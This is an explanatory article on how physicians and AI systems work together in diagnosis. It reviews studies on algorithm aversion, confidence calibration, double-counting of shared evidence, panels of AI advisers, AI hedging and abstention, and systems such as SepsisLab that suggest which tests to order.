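Judging a team against the better of its two members sets a demanding standard. A hospital often doesn't know in advance whether its physicians or its AI will do better. Choosing the better member after the experiment also favors whichever one had good luck in it. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so few could have used the kind of chatbot people now consult.

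According to a Medical Economics article, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. The article attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies on the subject have found this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

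In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave fifty physicians complex written cases and let half of the physicians use GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or they may not have known how to ask for what they needed. The trial did not test these explanations. Everett and colleagues later found a clear benefit from a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its opinion with the clinician's, so the way physicians use a model probably accounts for some of the difference between their scores with GPT-4 and its score alone.

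As AI improves, checks that lead people to reject its correct answers do more damage to overall accuracy. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a check that makes people more skeptical improves overall accuracy only if it raises their accuracy on the AI's errors by more than 19 percentage points for every point it lowers their accuracy on its correct answers. But some errors do more harm than others. If wrongly overruling the AI leads to an extra scan and wrongly following it leads to a missed cancer, a hospital could reasonably accept a check that lowers average accuracy.

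People both accept wrong AI answers and reject right ones because they have trouble telling them apart. Even the independent second person in Berger and colleagues' comparison did better than the advised person mostly by siding with the AI more often, whether or not it was right, and much less by knowing when to agree.

People can more easily tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice when checking it takes little effort. In a Swedish breast screening trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez reviews, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Radiologists needed only seconds to inspect a region the AI had marked, but checking a chatbot's diagnosis of a complicated illness may take nearly as much thought as making the diagnosis. Sánchez suggests this difference as a reason AI has helped more with images than with open-ended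 diagnosis, though no study has tested the idea directly.

Sánchez also suggests that hospitals study how often clinicians override an AI. A rate near zero could mean that nobody is checking, or that the AI is very good. A hospital could tell which by reviewing a sample of cases once the true diagnosis is known, and counting separately how often clinicians overrode the AI when it was right and when it was wrong.

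## How teams should handle uncertainty and agreement

Members of a team can't check everything the others tell them, so they have to judge how much to believe. Uncertainty management means keeping alternative explanations open until the evidence rules them out, stating how confident one is, and deciding when to seek more evidence. An AI can help with all of this, but it can also make a team overconfident, for example by agreeing with a clinician when it has no information that the clinician lacks.

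### What a confidence score should mean

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of statements that are right. An AI that gives 50 diagnoses, each with 80% confidence, is well calibrated at that level if 40 of them are right and overconfident if only 30 are.

To be useful, an AI's confidence scores need to be well calibrated and also higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An AI that is right in 70% of cases and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help anyone find the 30% that are wrong.

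A team that consults several AI systems also needs their confidence scores to be comparable. Gor, Sung and colleagues (*AI, Take the Wheel*, 2026) ran trivia matches with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents, which used older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two agents, and then settled on a final answer. When one question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Teams rarely gave the confidence scores as their reason for revising an answer, but when they did, they were right only 52.3% of the time.

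### When agreement adds evidence

Suppose a patient is equally likely to have disease A or disease B, and a clinician finds a sign that is four times as likely under A as under B. The odds are now 4 to 1, so the probability of A is 80%. If an AI then also names A, how much its answer raises that probability depends on the evidence behind it.

| Evidence behind the AI's answer | Odds of A | Probability of A |
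|---|---|---|
| New and as strong as the clinician's | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Partly new, with the new part twice as likely under A | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| The clinician's sign again | 4 to 1 | 80% |

The clinician may see the same words on the screen in all three cases. If the AI's answer is based only on the clinician's own evidence, a clinician who treats it as an independent opinion will be 94% sure when 80% is justified.

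The error can be much larger with rare diseases. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A clinician and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, while two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If the AI's flag repeats the clinician's, the probability stays at 6.5%. A team that treated everyone with two such flags would treat about 15 patients for each one who had the disease.

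### Counting the same evidence twice

Treating sources as independent when they share evidence is called correlation neglect. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists made this mistake by treating AI predictions as independent of their own readings of the same X-rays.

Amin and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out when this does harm. A person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity by averaging many small clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how accurate both estimates are but wrongly assumes they are independent.

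The model measures information by its precision, which is higher when an estimate tends to be closer to the truth. Let p be the precision of what anyone would know beforehand, h that of the person's clues and a that of the AI's. With T = p + h + a, the person's average squared error with the AI is

1/T + 2λa/T².

The first term is the error the person would have if the sources really were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. Without the AI, the person's error is 1/(p + h). If p and h are both 1, that is 0.50, and the formula gives these errors with the AI:

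| Share of the AI's clues the person already has | AI with a quarter of the person's information | AI with as much information as the person |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.469 | 0.389 |
| 60% | 0.504 | 0.467 |
| 90% | 0.533 | 0.533 |

When the overlap is below one half, the AI always helps. Above one half, the AI helps only if a is greater than (p + h)(2λ − 1), and a weaker AI makes the person do worse. At 60% overlap in this example, the AI needs at least 40% as much information as the person to help. Above a higher cutoff, which is 75% here, either the person alone or the AI alone does better than the two together.

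A person who allowed for the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's would never be worse off for seeing the AI's answer. Better AI models don't by themselves stop people from counting shared evidence twice. If a new AI draws on the same sources as the old one, it gains clues the person already has and clues they lack in roughly the same proportion as before, so the overlap hardly changes. If the AI is strong enough, the theoretical model predicts that it will do better alone than a person who keeps counting the shared evidence twice.

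These results are theoretical, and the overlap would be hard to measure in a hospital. The model also assumes that people give the AI's estimate the full weight it would deserve if it were independent. In practice, people often give advice too little weight. This would partly offset the double counting, so the harm may be smaller than the model predicts.

A team can reduce the overlap by giving the AI evidence that nobody else has read, and by getting its opinion before telling it a clinician's diagnosis, as Lopez and colleagues recommend.

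### Asking several AI advisers

A panel of AI advisers could provide more independent evidence or just make one mistake look like a consensus. *More Isn't Always Better* tested panels of one, three and five advisers with 348 online participants, who predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters would want to meet again. For each of 50 cases, participants answered, read the advice and answered again.

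Each adviser was a simple statistical model that was right on exactly 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations. Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time. Final answers were better with three advisers than with one on the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task (a median of 68% against 64%), but not clearly better on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not clearly better than one on any task.

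If three advisers were independent and each 70% accurate, their majority would be right 78% of the time, and a majority of five would be right 84% of the time. The advisers in the experiment had learned from the same 500 examples, so they probably shared many mistakes. Participants also didn't always follow the majority.

Divided panels still helped in many cases. Participants became more accurate after seeing a 2–1 or 4–1 split on all three tasks, but not after a 3–2 split on any of them. The difference between 2–1 and 3–2 is surprising, because only the margin should matter when advisers are independent and equally accurate. If each adviser is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 70% of the time after either of those votes, and 93% of the time after a 4–1 vote.

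The researchers suggest that five conflicting explanations confused people, and participants did become less confident after 3–2 splits on two of the tasks. But the splits arose naturally, so the cases that produced them may also have been harder, and the majority may have been less reliable on them.

Agreement among the advisers made people conform more, whether the advice was right or wrong. The table covers panels of three in cases where a participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

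| Task | Switched when the majority was right: unanimous / 2–1 | Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong: unanimous / 2–1 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% / 46% | 21% / 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% / 31% | 42% / 75% |
| Dating | 59% / 37% | 32% / 65% |

A single dissenting adviser makes it easier for people to keep a right answer, but also makes them more likely to reject good advice. In the reoffending task with five advisers, when the majority was right, participants switched to its answer 68% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 35% of the time if one adviser dissented. Following a unanimous panel is often sensible because such panels tend to be right more often.

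Giving the advisers names, faces and a conversational tone did not clearly change how accurate participants were or how much they relied on the advice.

### When an AI agrees with a wrong answer

In the trivia matches, collaboration worked well overall. Teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. But Gor and colleagues found much worse results when an agent agreed with a team's mistake. If one agent repeated the wrong answer and the other had the right one, teams failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% across all opportunities to adopt a right answer. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a right answer more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall.

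The researchers attribute the 64.5% to confirmation bias, but part of it is hindsight. A team with one agent agreeing and one disagreeing has some reason to keep its answer. This reasonable policy looks careless if we consider only the cases where the answer was wrong. Questions on which people and an agent make the same mistake are also likely to have unusually tempting wrong answers.

Teams could do better by comparing the agents' reasons. In one match, an agent agreed with the players at 95% confidence, while another gave a different answer at 80%. The players noticed that the second agent had cited the text of the question, so they switched to its answer, which was right. In general, explanations that cited specific clues helped people abandon wrong answers 12% more often.

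Players also learned which agents to believe. On the hardest questions, when the agents disagreed, teams picked the right agent 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later. But trivia players learn the right answer within moments, while clinicians may wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was correct, or never find out. A hospital would therefore need to collect and share this feedback deliberately.

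### Showing how sure the AI is

The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that language models rarely hedge unless prompted, and tend to be strongly overconfident when asked to express confidence. Experiments have linked this overconfidence to people relying on models too much.

Microsoft's design guide *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends having the model use first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" to reduce overreliance. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and should be tested with the people who will use the system.

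A hedge helps only if it appears on answers that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and hedges at random. About nine out of ten hedges will then cast doubt on a correct answer, and anyone who takes them seriously will probably make worse decisions.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) studied GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on puzzles in which a worker has to identify a piece from a helper's description. The models seldom asked for clarification when descriptions were vague. They could express their doubt better when told to state how likely each candidate piece was, and these stated probabilities were better calibrated than the models' raw internal probabilities.

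In an exploratory study with 210 people, hedging affected how confident the AI worker seemed and what people decided. But hedging based on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty could do more harm than good. Better average calibration was evidently not enough to make the AI hedge in the right places.

A single confidence score is also a poor fit for a chatbot's reply, which may contain a well-established fact, a guess about the patient and a treatment recommendation. A clinician needs to know which of these is uncertain. "I am sure about the low pressure, but I have no information about the right lung" is more useful than "I am 70% sure", because the clinician then knows what to check.

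Even a well-placed warning doesn't show who should decide instead. If the AI is only 60% sure of a diagnosis, but the clinician would be right 50% of the time in such cases, rejecting the AI's answer makes a correct diagnosis less likely. *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?* (Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn, 2025) combines displays of model uncertainty with guidance on what people and AI are each good at, and takes into account how familiar users are with the display format. In a hospital, such guidance might explain that the AI is better at detecting small changes on a scan, while the clinician knows the patient's history. The guidance would have to be specific to the task and kept up to date, since a new model may have different strengths.

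### An AI that withholds its answer

An AI could also withhold its recommendation when it is unsure, which researchers call selective prediction. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of medical image questions, proposes showing clinicians a recommendation only if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, such as 6 on a scale from 1 to 10. Clinicians would then have fewer recommendations to check, and a larger share of them would be right.

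Simulations of this approach usually assume that when the AI abstains, people decide as they would without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*. Each clinician assessed nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were contributing. A patient could have any combination of the three.

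The clinicians had no AI for the first three patients. For the other six, about half of the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. For the rest, the researchers hid some predictions and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead. The hidden predictions were right only 10% of the time on average, and the others 91%. The table covers only the judgments for which the AI's prediction was unreliable.

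| | No AI | Unreliable prediction shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses correct | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Absent conditions diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Present conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Treatment decisions correct | 64% | 53% | 58% |

Abstaining prevented most of the damage to diagnostic accuracy, but clinicians diagnosed fewer conditions than they did without AI, whether or not the patient had them. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, which could be due to chance. Missed treatments rose by 35% relative to the rate without AI, a statistically significant increase.

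Whether this trade is acceptable depends on how much harm each error does. By these figures, among 100 patients with a condition and 100 without it, abstaining leads to seven more missed diagnoses and six fewer false ones than having no AI. If a missed diagnosis does more harm than a false one, clinicians would be better off without the AI in these cases. Compared with showing the unreliable prediction, abstaining leads to two more missed diagnoses and 22 fewer false ones, which is usually a good trade.

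When the AI withheld a score for a condition, clinicians may have assumed the condition was absent, much as people with an automated aid miss problems when no alarm sounds. They had to pass a check that they understood the message, so a short explanation evidently doesn't prevent this. The conditions the AI scored may also have come to mind more easily. The display could ask clinicians to record the evidence for and against each condition without a score, but this hasn't been tested.

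The results probably overstate the benefit of selective prediction, because the researchers knew which predictions were wrong when they chose what to hide. A real system would have to use its own confidence to decide what to hide, so it would hide more correct predictions and show more confident mistakes. The cases without AI also always came first, so fatigue or practice could explain some of the differences.

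### Suggesting what to check next

When an AI is unsure, identifying which piece of evidence would settle the question can be more useful than giving a warning or staying silent. In *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2024) designed SepsisLab, an early system of this kind. They first interviewed six clinicians whose hospital used a commercial sepsis alert and found that the clinicians ignored it. One said that following it would put them "three to four hours behind" their own diagnoses, and others complained that a risk score didn't help them decide what to do next.

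SepsisLab predicts a patient's risk of developing sepsis within four hours, even if most laboratory results are missing. It chooses which tests to suggest in three steps:

1. It fills in the missing results with plausible values many times and calculates the risk each time. The spread of these risks is its uncertainty.
2. For each missing test, it tries a range of possible results and calculates how much uncertainty would remain on average.
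3. It ranks the five tests that would reduce the uncertainty most.

Before ordering a test, the clinician can select it on the screen and see how much it is expected to narrow the range of predicted risk.

The model predicted sepsis in past patient records nearly as well with the 9.6% of laboratory results that the system requested as with all of them. Its AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, was 0.79 with no laboratory results, 0.89 with the requested results, and 0.90 with all of them.

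The test that most reduces uncertainty isn't always the one most worth ordering. If a test narrows the estimated risk from 70–95% to 80–85%, but the team would give antibiotics anywhere in that range, the result won't change the treatment. SepsisLab ranks tests without accounting for treatment or the cost of a test, so the clinician has to consider both.

The same six clinicians tried SepsisLab and liked it. They described it as more of a teammate than a competitor, and all said they would use its test suggestions. But Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the system improved the clinicians' decisions.

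The evidence for ACTMED, a later system, is similar. In *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025), three clinicians and two senior medical students reviewed its choice of tests and the resulting changes in estimated risk, and judged them reasonable in 94.5% of cases. But clinicians might have chosen the same tests anyway. Showing a benefit would require comparing the diagnoses, delays and number of tests of clinicians with and without the suggestions.

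An experiment on children's trauma care comes closer to such a comparison, although its AI summarized information and did not select tests. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested 35 specialists with no AI support, an AI summary of the patient's information, or the summary with recommendations. Only the summary with recommendations significantly improved diagnostic accuracy over no support, and it didn't slow decisions. Designers therefore can't assume that supporting the search for evidence works better than giving an answer. With so few participants, though, the experiment may have failed to detect a benefit from the summary alone.

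Sometimes the best way to get more evidence is to begin treatment cautiously. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, clinicians often dealt with uncertainty by giving a critically ill patient a small amount of fluid and watching what happened. One said that "response to treatment is diagnostic information". Moderate risk scores from an AI encouraged some of them to prioritize gathering information. This approach lets a team act without settling on a diagnosis, but it suits only treatments that are safe in small amounts and show their effects quickly. It doesn't suit putting a needle in the chest, for example, which can't be done in a small amount and is hard to undo.
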